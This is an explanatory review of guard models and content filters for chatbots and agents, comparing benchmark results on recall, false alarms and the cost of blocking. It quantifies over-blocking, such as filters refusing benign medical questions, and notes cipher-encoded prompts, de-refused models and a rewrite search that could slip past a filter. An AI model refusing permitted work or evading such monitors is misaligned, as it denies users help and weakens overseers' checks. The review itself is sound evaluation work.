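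A fine-tuned encoder such as HateBERT learns what counts as inappropriate only from labelled examples, while a guard model also receives a written policy with each text it judges. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model whose prompt lists 13 kinds of harm, including violence, fraud and unqualified professional advice. The conversation follows the list, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" separately for the user's message and the chatbot's reply. Software can turn the probabilities of the two words into a score, as with other guard models.

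Developers train many guard models on one fixed list of harms, so rewriting the policy does not always change what the model filters. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 guard models, of which only six accept categories defined by the operator. Google's ShieldGemma covers sexual content, dangerous content, hate and harassment, so fraud falls outside its policy.

An encoder can still be the better choice for an operator who has labelled examples. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) tested the encoder Laya on Chinese legal and compliance questions. Before fine-tuning, Laya wrongly flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions, such as whether posting a certain slogan abroad is a crime. After fine-tuning, it wrongly flagged one, and its misses fell from 57 to 6 out of 369. It took about 22 milliseconds per question, compared with Chen's estimate of 200 to 600 for guard models like Llama Guard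 3. But fine-tuning also lowered its accuracy on a general safety test from 60.3% to 56.8%. Adding 458 general examples to the training data raised that accuracy to 65.1%.

### A medical benchmark

In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) used four guard models to screen users' questions before a chatbot answered them. Their 1,100 harmful queries cover ten topics, including covert poisoning and lethal overdoses, and about 40% are disguised as professional questions. The 1,000 benign queries are US medical licensing exam questions. The paper gives different false-positive rates in its main text and appendix without explaining why.

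| Guard | Harmful queries blocked | Benign queries blocked, main text | Benign queries blocked, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | – |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The discrepancy matters most for ShieldGemma. If 2% of queries were harmful, its precision would be 61% with the appendix's rate but 27% with the main text's. At the same base rate, and with either set of rates, Llama Guard is a better choice than OpenAI's endpoint if a miss is at least six or seven times as bad as a false alarm.

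Exam questions are probably an easy test of over-blocking, since most have nothing to do with harming anyone. The benign questions Llama Guard blocked include one about relieving breathlessness in dying patients and one about preventing breathing problems under sedation in intensive care. Clinicians in these areas would probably see a much higher rate of false alarms than the average.

### What a fixed refusal replaces

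Li and colleagues also evaluated the replies users would receive. When a guard flagged a query, the software returned a standard refusal without passing the query to the chatbot. GPT-5-mini then scored each reply to the harmful queries. A reply earned full marks for "safe helpfulness" if it withheld dangerous details and still gave useful guidance, such as general safety advice and a suggestion to see a doctor.

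| Chatbot | Unsafe replies, no filter | Unsafe replies, Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness, no filter | Safe helpfulness, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2 | 1.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3 | 1.3 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6 | 1.3 |

Llama-3.1 already handled nearly all the queries well. The filter prevented about 16 unsafe replies in 1,100, but it also replaced the equivalent of more than 1,000 careful, useful replies with a bare refusal, losing roughly 60 good replies for each bad one prevented. When the same filter screened OpenBioLLM, a medical model that often gave dangerous answers, it lost only about 0.6 good replies for each bad one prevented.

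OpenAI's endpoint did worse behind Llama-3.1. It cut safe helpfulness to 50.8 and left the share of unsafe replies at 1.6%, so it seems to have blocked almost none of the queries that Llama-3.1 answered unsafely. These small percentages are uncertain because GPT-5-mini disagreed with human annotators on 9% of its safety judgements in a sample of 200.

Helpfulness matters even when every query is harmful. One of the ten topics is suicide, and someone asking about a fatal dose may need a crisis line more than anything else. An operator could put a crisis line's details in the standard refusal, or filter the chatbot's reply instead of the question, so that careful replies might pass.

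Another inconsistency is that the paper's count of harmful queries blocked by ShieldGemma, 1,044, implies a recall of 94.9% instead of 98.5%. The helpfulness scores support the higher figure. At 94.9% recall, about 56 harmful queries would have reached Llama-3.1, and its usual careful replies would have raised safe helpfulness to about 5, but the reported score was 1.3.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

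Choi and colleagues made a harder test from harmful and benign questions about similar technical subjects. They collected 2,646 terms in finance, medicine and law from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful questions around them. One is about how to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. The test set has 2,275 prompts, 1,188 of them with replies.

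The team reported several measures for each guard, including recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which holds every guard to the same limit on over-blocking. To compute it, the evaluator finds the threshold at which a guard flags 1% of acceptable texts, then measures the share of harmful texts that score above it. The table gives the results on replies, in percent. All columns except F1 are averages over the three fields.

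| Guard | F1 | Recall, default threshold | False-positive rate, default threshold | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1, 7B | 46.5 | 27.3 | 0.5 | 35.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 75.3 | 73.9 | 33.0 | 14.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.2 | 76.1 | 9.3 | 48.1 | 65.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 9.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 58.5 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 77.4 | 62.9 | 1.1 | 64.2 | 82.0 |
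| ExpGuard, 7B | 92.7 | 89.5 | 6.8 | 64.2 | 86.6 |

The second Llama Guard has a much higher F1 than the first, which Meta described in *Llama Guard* (2023), but at a 1% false-positive rate it catches less than half as many harmful replies. Its high F1 comes from flagging a third of acceptable replies, which lowers F1 only slightly here because 57% of the replies are harmful. If only 2% were harmful and the error rates at default settings stayed the same, F1 would be about 36% for the first version and 8% for the second. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on the share of harmful replies.

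F1 also depends on both how well a guard ranks texts and where its developers set the threshold. ShieldGemma looks useless by F1, but it catches more than a third of the harmful replies when the threshold is lowered to allow 1% false alarms. Llama Guard 2, by contrast, gives some acceptable replies such high scores that no threshold would make it a good filter here.

ExpGuard's F1 on replies is 15 points higher than WildGuard's, but its lead disappears at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of the F1 gain therefore comes from flagging more replies. On users' prompts, ExpGuard has a clear lead at the same rate, with a recall of 86.2%, compared with 67.0% for WildGuard and 35.5% for Llama Guard 3. Its weakest result is on medical replies, where its recall is 42.7%, below WildGuard's 47.7%.

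The tie on replies is weak evidence in either direction. Judging from the published rates, the test set has about 204 acceptable replies in finance, 187 in medicine and 124 in law. A 1% limit on false alarms allows two in finance and one in each of the other fields, so a single acceptable reply with an unusually high score can move the threshold a long way. The results at a 5% limit are steadier, and ExpGuard is ahead by 4.6 points there.

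Some of ExpGuard's advantage must also come from learning its developers' labels. Three language models labelled each text, and the team kept it if at least two chose the same category. In one example, two of the three classed a question about a standard wrist test for carpal tunnel syndrome as unqualified professional advice, though many operators would want their chatbot to answer it. Bank professionals checked the finance labels, but no experts checked the medical or legal ones.

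Setting a guard's threshold at a fixed false-positive rate is only useful if its scores are spread out. Na tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides, and 99.8% of its scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

The share of harmless prompts flagged also changes with the traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested several monitors, including Llama Guard 3, with thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. An operator who has budgeted reviewers for a 1% rate could need two or three times as many.

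### Prompts, reasoning and replies

Wu and colleagues tested guard models on the question, the chatbot's reasoning and its final answer. In one example, the chatbot describes ways to get mace past airport security in its reasoning, then refuses to help in its final answer.

The team took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from existing collections and had four models respond, two of them altered to stop refusing. This produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, reasoning and reply. Three other language models labelled each part by majority vote. The 18 guard models had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on replies and 66.3% on reasoning. The best on replies, YuFeng-XGuard with 8 billion parameters, caught 89.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 14.8% of safe ones. If 2% of replies were unsafe, about 11% of the replies it flagged would be unsafe.

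ShieldGemma did badly at all three stages. Wu and colleagues report that its false-positive rate was much higher than its miss rate, but they show the rates only in a chart. The published F1 scores still set limits on them. If b is the share of unsafe texts, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

f = b · (2r/F1 − r − 1) / (1 − b).

The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.494 on prompts, about 53% of which were unsafe. Because its false-positive rate was higher than its miss rate, it must have flagged more than 52% of the safe prompts and at most about 62% of the unsafe ones. Flagging every prompt would have given a higher F1, about 0.69.

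### Why ShieldGemma's results differ so much

The table puts these limits beside the results from the other two studies.

| Study | ShieldGemma version | Texts | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2B | Medical prompts | 98.5% | 1.3% or 5.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | 9B | Medical prompts | 23.9% | 0.3% |
| Choi and colleagues | 9B | Medical, financial and legal replies | 5.6% | 0.0% |
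| Wu and colleagues | 2B | General prompts | at most 62% | over 52% |
| Wu and colleagues | 9B | General replies | 60% to 90% | over 39% |

Model size and stage can't explain the gap between the first and fourth rows, because both teams ran the 2-billion-parameter version on users' prompts. Size does matter for Llama Guard 3. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists F1 scores of 49.6% and 47.2% for the smallest version on two general tests, compared with 77.3% and 76.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

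The threshold is an unlikely explanation too. Li and colleagues flagged a query if ShieldGemma's probability of a violation was above 0.5. Wu and colleagues don't state a threshold, but they ran the guard models at a temperature of 0, which makes a model give its most likely answer. With two possible answers, this is nearly the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

A guard model's measured performance depends heavily on the test data. Choi and colleagues ran the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on several sets of prompts, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% on their own set to 17.4% on one from OpenAI. Its recall on those two sets was 10% and 90%, respectively. Li and colleagues' benchmark may be unusually easy because its harmful queries and exam questions come from such different sources. The smallest Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of about 96% on it, twice its score on the general tests.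 On Choi and colleagues' medical prompts, where harmful and benign questions share technical vocabulary, even the larger version missed 40% of the harmful questions and flagged 16% of the benign ones.

But none of Choi and colleagues' false-positive rates for ShieldGemma is close to the 52% implied by Wu and colleagues' results, so the way each team ran the model may matter as well. Wu and colleagues' sources had disguised some prompts with ciphers and other encodings. On these prompts and the texts that followed from them, the two ShieldGemma versions had identical F1 scores at every stage and in both languages, as they would if both versions flagged everything. The wording of the policy in the prompt could cause the model to do that, but Wu and colleagues don't give the wording they used for ShieldGemma.

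A statement such as "ShieldGemma blocks 1.3% of benign questions" is of little use to an operator without the model's size, threshold and prompt, and a description of the questions. Even then, the rate applies only to similar questions. Someone running a chatbot for hospital staff should collect a few hundred real questions about sedation, overdoses and end-of-life care, and count how many the guard blocks.

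## Where the filter sits and what follows a flag: a Microsoft study

In the medical benchmark, guard models screened users' questions and prevented nearly all of a well-behaved chatbot's careful answers. Screening the replies instead would have kept many of those answers, but it might also have let through a larger number of dangerous ones. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off for Microsoft's own filter and tested whether software can repair a flagged reply instead of blocking it.

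### One filter in two places

The test set has 1,250 English conversations, each with one prompt and one reply. Trained annotators wrote the prompts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm, at severity levels from safe to high. The team sent the prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filters switched off. Annotators rated each prompt and reply separately, and a text counts as harmful if its severity is medium or high in any category. There were 618 harmful prompts but only 46 harmful replies. An ordinary chatbot receives far fewer harmful prompts, so the percentages below don't predict rates in a real product.

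The filter is Azure AI Content Safety, set to flag content of medium severity or higher. Hu and colleagues judged each arrangement by what the user received. A reply is useful if the user sees it and it is harmless and relevant to the prompt. A blocked conversation counts as neither useful nor harmful. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Arrangement | Conversations blocked | Useful replies shown | Harmful replies shown |
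|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 1,175 (94.00%) | 46 (3.68%) |
| Filter on replies | 120 | 1,071 (85.68%) | 30 (2.40%) |
| Filter on prompts | 622 | 598 (47.84%) | 16 (1.28%) |
| Filter on both | 651 | 573 (45.84%) | 12 (0.96%) |

When it screened replies, the filter caught 16 of the 46 harmful ones, a recall of 35%. It blocked 120 replies in all, so its precision was 13%. The other 104 blocked replies were useful.

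The same filter was very accurate at detecting harmful prompts. The published rates imply that it flagged 581 of the 618 harmful prompts and only 41 harmless ones, for a recall of 94% and a precision of 93%. But only 30 of these 622 blocks stopped a harmful reply, because the chatbots refused or safely handled most of the harmful prompts on their own.

A prompt filter also has little chance of catching a harmful reply to a harmless prompt. There were nine such cases. In one, the prompt said only that the thumbscrew is an instrument of torture from early modern Europe. GPT-4 described how it crushes fingers, and annotators rated the reply as medium violence.

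### The price of each harmful reply stopped

The next table compares the arrangements in pairs. It shows how many useful replies are lost for each harmful one stopped, calculated from the paper's counts and percentages. The last column gives the same ratio for the team's public test, which used prompts from the ToxicChat collection.

| Change | Harmful replies stopped | Useful replies lost | Price | Price in the public test |
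|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start filtering replies | 16 | 104 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Add a prompt filter to the reply filter | 18 | 498 | 28 | 22 |
| Replace the reply filter with a prompt filter | 14 | 473 | 34 | 25 |
| Add a reply filter to the prompt filter | 4 | 25 | 6.3 | 13 |

Adding the prompt filter raises recall but loses 28 useful replies for each extra harmful one stopped. The reply filter alone is the better choice if showing a harmful reply is between 6.5 and 28 times as bad as losing a useful one. The figure of 28 is rough because it is based on only 18 harmful replies, and chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 18 to 47.

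By default, Microsoft screens both prompts and replies at medium severity, which is the arrangement with the fewest useful replies in the table.

Hu and colleagues instead recommend that the operator set a limit on the share of conversations that may end with a harmful reply, then pick the arrangement with the most useful replies among those that meet it. On this benchmark, the operator would pick the reply filter if the limit is 2.40% or higher, the prompt filter from 1.28% up to 2.40%, and both filters from 0.96% up to 1.28%. No arrangement meets a limit below 0.96%.

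A limit also implies how many useful replies the operator will give up to stop one harmful reply, and the two can conflict. With a limit of 2%, the rule selects the prompt filter alone. Compared with the reply filter, this loses 34 useful replies for each additional harmful one stopped. Yet the rule rejects using both filters, which would stop four more harmful replies and lose about six useful ones for each. No fixed exchange rate would justify that choice, because if stopping a harmful reply matters enough to make the prompt filter better than the reply filter, using both is better still. The same is true in the public test.

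A limit on harmful replies makes sense when a contract or a regulator imposes it. Otherwise the operator would do better to decide how many useful replies it would give up to block one harmful reply. Limits are also hard to check with small samples. The reply filter let through 30 harmful replies in 1,250 conversations, and the 95% interval for its true rate is 1.69% to 3.41%, so the sample is too small to tell whether the filter meets a 2% limit.

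Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the filter's threshold lowered to low severity, and counted low-severity replies as harmful too. The reply filter then caught 95 of 141 harmful replies, a recall of 67%, but blocked 417 useful ones, or 4.4 for each harmful reply it caught. It blocked 41% of all conversations. Because the team changed the filter's setting and the definition of harm together, the result doesn't show how many of the original 46 harmful replies the lower setting would catch. At the high setting, the filter blocked 22 replies but none of the seven that people had rated as highly harmful.

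### Whether a polite refusal is worth keeping

The figure of 28 depends heavily on what counts as a useful reply. Hu and colleagues count refusals as useful if they respond to what the user wrote. For example, when somebody typed an insult about autistic people, GPT-5.1 offered to help if the user was frustrated, and annotators rated the reply as somewhat relevant. A filter that blocks the insult loses this reply, but few operators would mind.

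Suppose an operator worries only about blocking users who sent a harmless prompt. Adding the prompt filter to the reply filter blocks 39 more of these users and stops 18 harmful replies. That is about 2 extra blocks per harmful reply stopped, instead of 28. In the public test, the ratio falls from 22 to 3.7. By this count, using both filters looks reasonable.

The lower figure makes the prompt filter look better than it is, however, because one of the four subjects is self-harm and, as in the medical benchmark, a block can keep a caring answer from a user at risk. An operator could count lost replies to self-harm prompts in full and ignore lost replies to insults. The published totals don't separate the two, so an operator would have to label its own conversations to do this.

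### ToxicChat and production traffic

The prompts in the public test came from real users of an online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected them for *ToxicChat* over two weeks in the spring of 2023. To save labour, they used Perspective to dismiss prompts with very low toxicity scores. This step missed 1 of 48 toxic prompts in a trial. Four researchers labelled the rest. Of the 10,166 prompts, 7.1% were toxic.

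On these prompts, HateBERT had a recall of 77.3% and a precision of 6.3%, which is lower than the precision of about 7.1% that a filter would get by flagging everything. These figures imply that HateBERT flagged roughly 88% of the acceptable prompts, compared with 77.3% of the toxic ones. A RoBERTa encoder that Lin and colleagues trained on half of the collection reached a precision of 75.9% and a recall of 68.7% on the other half. This supports the earlier advice to label text from the setting where the filter will be used.

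Hu and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the 5,654 prompts that people had labelled. Language models judged 75 of the replies harmful. The filter was a T5 language model that ToxicChat's developers had fine-tuned on their own data. LMSYS's *ToxicChat-T5-Large Model Card* reports 80% precision and 85% recall on the test prompts. On GPT-5's replies to the test prompts that people had labelled, the filter's precision was 13% and its recall 41%, calculated from the counts in Hu and colleagues' study.

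Harmful replies are much rarer than toxic prompts, which explains most of the fall in precision but not the fall in recall. The filter was trained to recognise toxic requests, and harmful answers read differently. Its training texts were also short, while half of GPT-5's replies were longer than 215 words. Labelling errors may also be partly responsible, because the team checked its automatic judges against people only on prompts.

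Hu and colleagues used the same filter in both positions in each setting, so a filter trained on replies might change the results considerably. In other tests too, a guard model's results on prompts are a poor guide to its results on replies. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often guard models changed their decisions when retrieved documents were added to the context. GPT-oss-20B changed its decisions less often than all but one other model on prompts, but more often than any other model on replies.

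Microsoft also replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of production traffic. The system blocked 0.1489% of conversations with filters on both prompts and replies, compared with 0.1143% with the reply filter alone. The prompt filter added about 52 blocks and stopped about two harmful replies. It therefore blocked about 25 harmless replies for each harmful one it stopped, close to the benchmark's 28, but a ratio based on two harmful replies could easily be several times too high or too low.

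Even with both filters, about 118 harmful replies reached users in the replay, or one in 1,270. This number is doubtful because privacy rules kept people from reading the conversations, so a language model supplied all the labels. If the model mislabeled one harmless reply in 1,270 as harmful, that error alone would account for the whole count. The replay also has no relevance ratings, so it can't show how many useful replies the filters blocked.

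### Training on replies instead of prompts

OutGuard, a guard for models that read both images and text, shows how much the choice of labels matters. The guard, presented in *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026), reads the model's hidden states, which are the numbers the model computes for each word of its answer. Small classifiers at several layers of the model each give more weight to the words that seem most important, and a majority vote of these classifiers determines whether to block the answer.

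Five language models labelled the training examples. They counted an answer as unsafe only if it complied with a harmful request, so refusals and warnings counted as safe. The table shows how OutGuard performed on LLaVA 1.6, an open image-and-text model, compared with LoD, an existing guard that judges the input, and a version of LoD that Li and Zhan retrained on their own labels.

| Guard | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers blocked | Unsafe answers missed, new datasets | Safe answers blocked, new datasets |
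|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 0.0% | 82.2% |
| LoD, retrained on answer labels | 9.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 27.9% |
| OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 20.8% |

Most of the improvement on familiar data comes from the labels. Retraining LoD cut the share of safe answers it blocked from 62.5% to 11.2%, and OutGuard's more elaborate design cut it by less than four more percentage points. The retrained guard missed more unsafe answers, but its AUC rose from .62 to .95, so it had become better at separating safe answers from unsafe ones and hadn't just shifted its threshold.

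OutGuard still blocks too much for ordinary use. Half of its familiar examples are unsafe answers, but if only 2% of answers were unsafe and the error rates on the new datasets held, about 91% of the answers it blocked would be safe. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to avoid drowning in unpaid bills, it blocked 58% of answers from LLaVA and 63% from Qwen 3.5.

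Li and Zhan say OutGuard predicts an unsafe answer before the model has finished it, but their procedure uses the hidden states of every word in the answer, so it seems to save little time over an ordinary reply filter. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most models that companies offer only over the internet.

A compromise that works with any chatbot is to screen only some replies. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), software blocks a prompt immediately if its score is very high and checks the reply if the score is in a middle range. Replies to prompts with low scores go out unchecked. This saves time, but it would probably miss replies like the one about the thumbscrew.

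The same study supports the case against blocking on prompts alone. The input filter blocked 24 harmless XSTest prompts, while the chatbot itself refused only three more.

### Rewriting a flagged reply

In all the arrangements described so far, the system blocks whatever the filter flags. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, an application gets an error if the filter flags the prompt, and usually no text if it flags the reply. Hu and colleagues tried to give the user something better than a block, using a four-step process.

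1. The filter flags a reply.
2. Two small classifiers read the user's prompt. One decides whether to refuse or to rewrite the reply, and the other identifies the subject.
3. Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, writes the new text, following instructions chosen to suit those decisions.
4. The same filter checks the new text, and the software blocks it if the filter flags it again. There is no further attempt.

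In the Microsoft benchmark, 117 of the 120 flagged replies were replaced with new texts that passed the filter, and annotators judged all 117 safe and relevant. Blocks fell from 9.60% to 0.24% of conversations, and useful replies rose from 85.68% to 95.04%. The share of useful replies was slightly higher than with no filter, because some of the new texts replaced harmful replies. In the public test, blocks fell from 4.07% to 0.50%, and useful replies rose from 92.55% to 95.99%.

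Rewriting flagged replies did not improve recall, since the 30 harmful replies that the filter had missed still reached users. But raising recall loses far fewer useful replies when flagged replies are rewritten instead of blocked. With blocking, the reply filter lost 6.5 useful replies for each harmful one it stopped. With rewriting, it stopped the same 16 harmful replies and the number of useful replies went up. An operator could therefore lower the threshold and send many more replies to be rewritten, though Hu and colleagues tested rewriting only at medium severity.

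The equal count of 30 doesn't prove that rewriting is as safe as blocking. If 2.5% of rewritten texts were harmful, a sample of 117 would still contain no harmful texts about one time in 20. The team also used an automatic search to find instructions that produced texts the filter would pass. In the public version, passing the filter made up 60% of the score that guided the search, relevance 30% and a separate judgement of harmlessness 10%, with extra penalties for clearly harmful texts. Such a search could find wordings that get past the filter without being safer, so passing the second check is weak evidence of safety, and the human ratings are much better evidence.

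### What the new text leaves out

The score of 95.04% makes the rewritten replies look better than they are. The classifiers chose a refusal for 83 of the 120 flagged replies, but only 16 of the 120 were harmful, so at least 67 harmless replies were due to become refusals. In one case, a user claimed that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The chatbot's original reply explained why this is false and what does affect people's success. Both that reply and its replacement count as useful, although the replacement just said that the request violated a policy and suggested looking at evidence-based discussions.

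Hu and colleagues reviewed 109 of the new texts. The refusals averaged 61 words, compared with 326 for the replies they replaced. Full rewrites kept more, averaging 248 words compared with 382 for the originals, but they were often vague. When a user asked about fetish dating apps, the rewrite gave advice on privacy and meeting safely, but it removed the names of the apps and changed the subject to "alternative lifestyles".

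Some replies to prompts about self-harm lost their crisis-line details, but the shortened replies can still count as safe and relevant. The records don't show how often this happened. An operator could have the software add the details, just as it could add a standard refusal, because Microsoft's filter reports when it has flagged a reply for self-harm.

Rewriting also takes time. In the Microsoft version, choosing the instructions and writing the text took 0.47 seconds on average. When language models made the choices instead of small classifiers, the average was 13.8 seconds, nearly all of it spent on choosing. With GPT-5 as the rewriter, the average was never below 17 seconds. These times exclude the filter's checks. A check over the network averaged between 1.1 and 2.2 seconds, so the second check probably delays the user more than the fastest rewrite does. Averaged over all conversations,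 the 0.47-second delay is 0.045 seconds, but users with flagged replies wait the full time.

Filtering may also delay replies for everyone else. Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still generating it, so the operator must either hold each reply until the filter has checked it or risk having to retract text that the user has already read. Microsoft's service can send a reply in segments and stop when the filter detects something harmful, which leaves the user with only the beginning. If the filter is down or too slow, the service sends the reply unfiltered with an error notice, and the application has to check for that notice.

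### Agents that act before the check

A reply filter can prevent harm only if the reply itself causes the harm. Suppose an office assistant can send email, and a user asks it to forward a colleague's medical file to the whole department. The assistant sends the file and then replies, "Done, I've forwarded it." That reply contains nothing for the filter to flag, and blocking it wouldn't undo the email. Hu and colleagues tested only single replies from chatbots, and warn that agents may need checks on the input or on each action.

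OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put the check next to the tool that takes the action, so that it runs before, for example, an email is sent. For sensitive actions, the software can pause until a person approves. A filter on the user's request can also act too late. In a software kit from OpenAI, input checks run alongside the agent by default to save time, so the agent may already have used a tool when the check flags the request. Developers can make the agent wait for the check, but this delays every request.

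Microsoft lets operators screen an agent at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The agent's settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If they cover only the user's input and the final output, no filter screens a tool call, such as one that sends an email.

The consequences of errors in the chatbot tests don't carry over to such checks. If a person can approve a blocked email, a wrong block means one confirmation click for the user, whereas a missed violation may expose a colleague's illness to an entire department. The earlier argument for prioritizing recall therefore applies.
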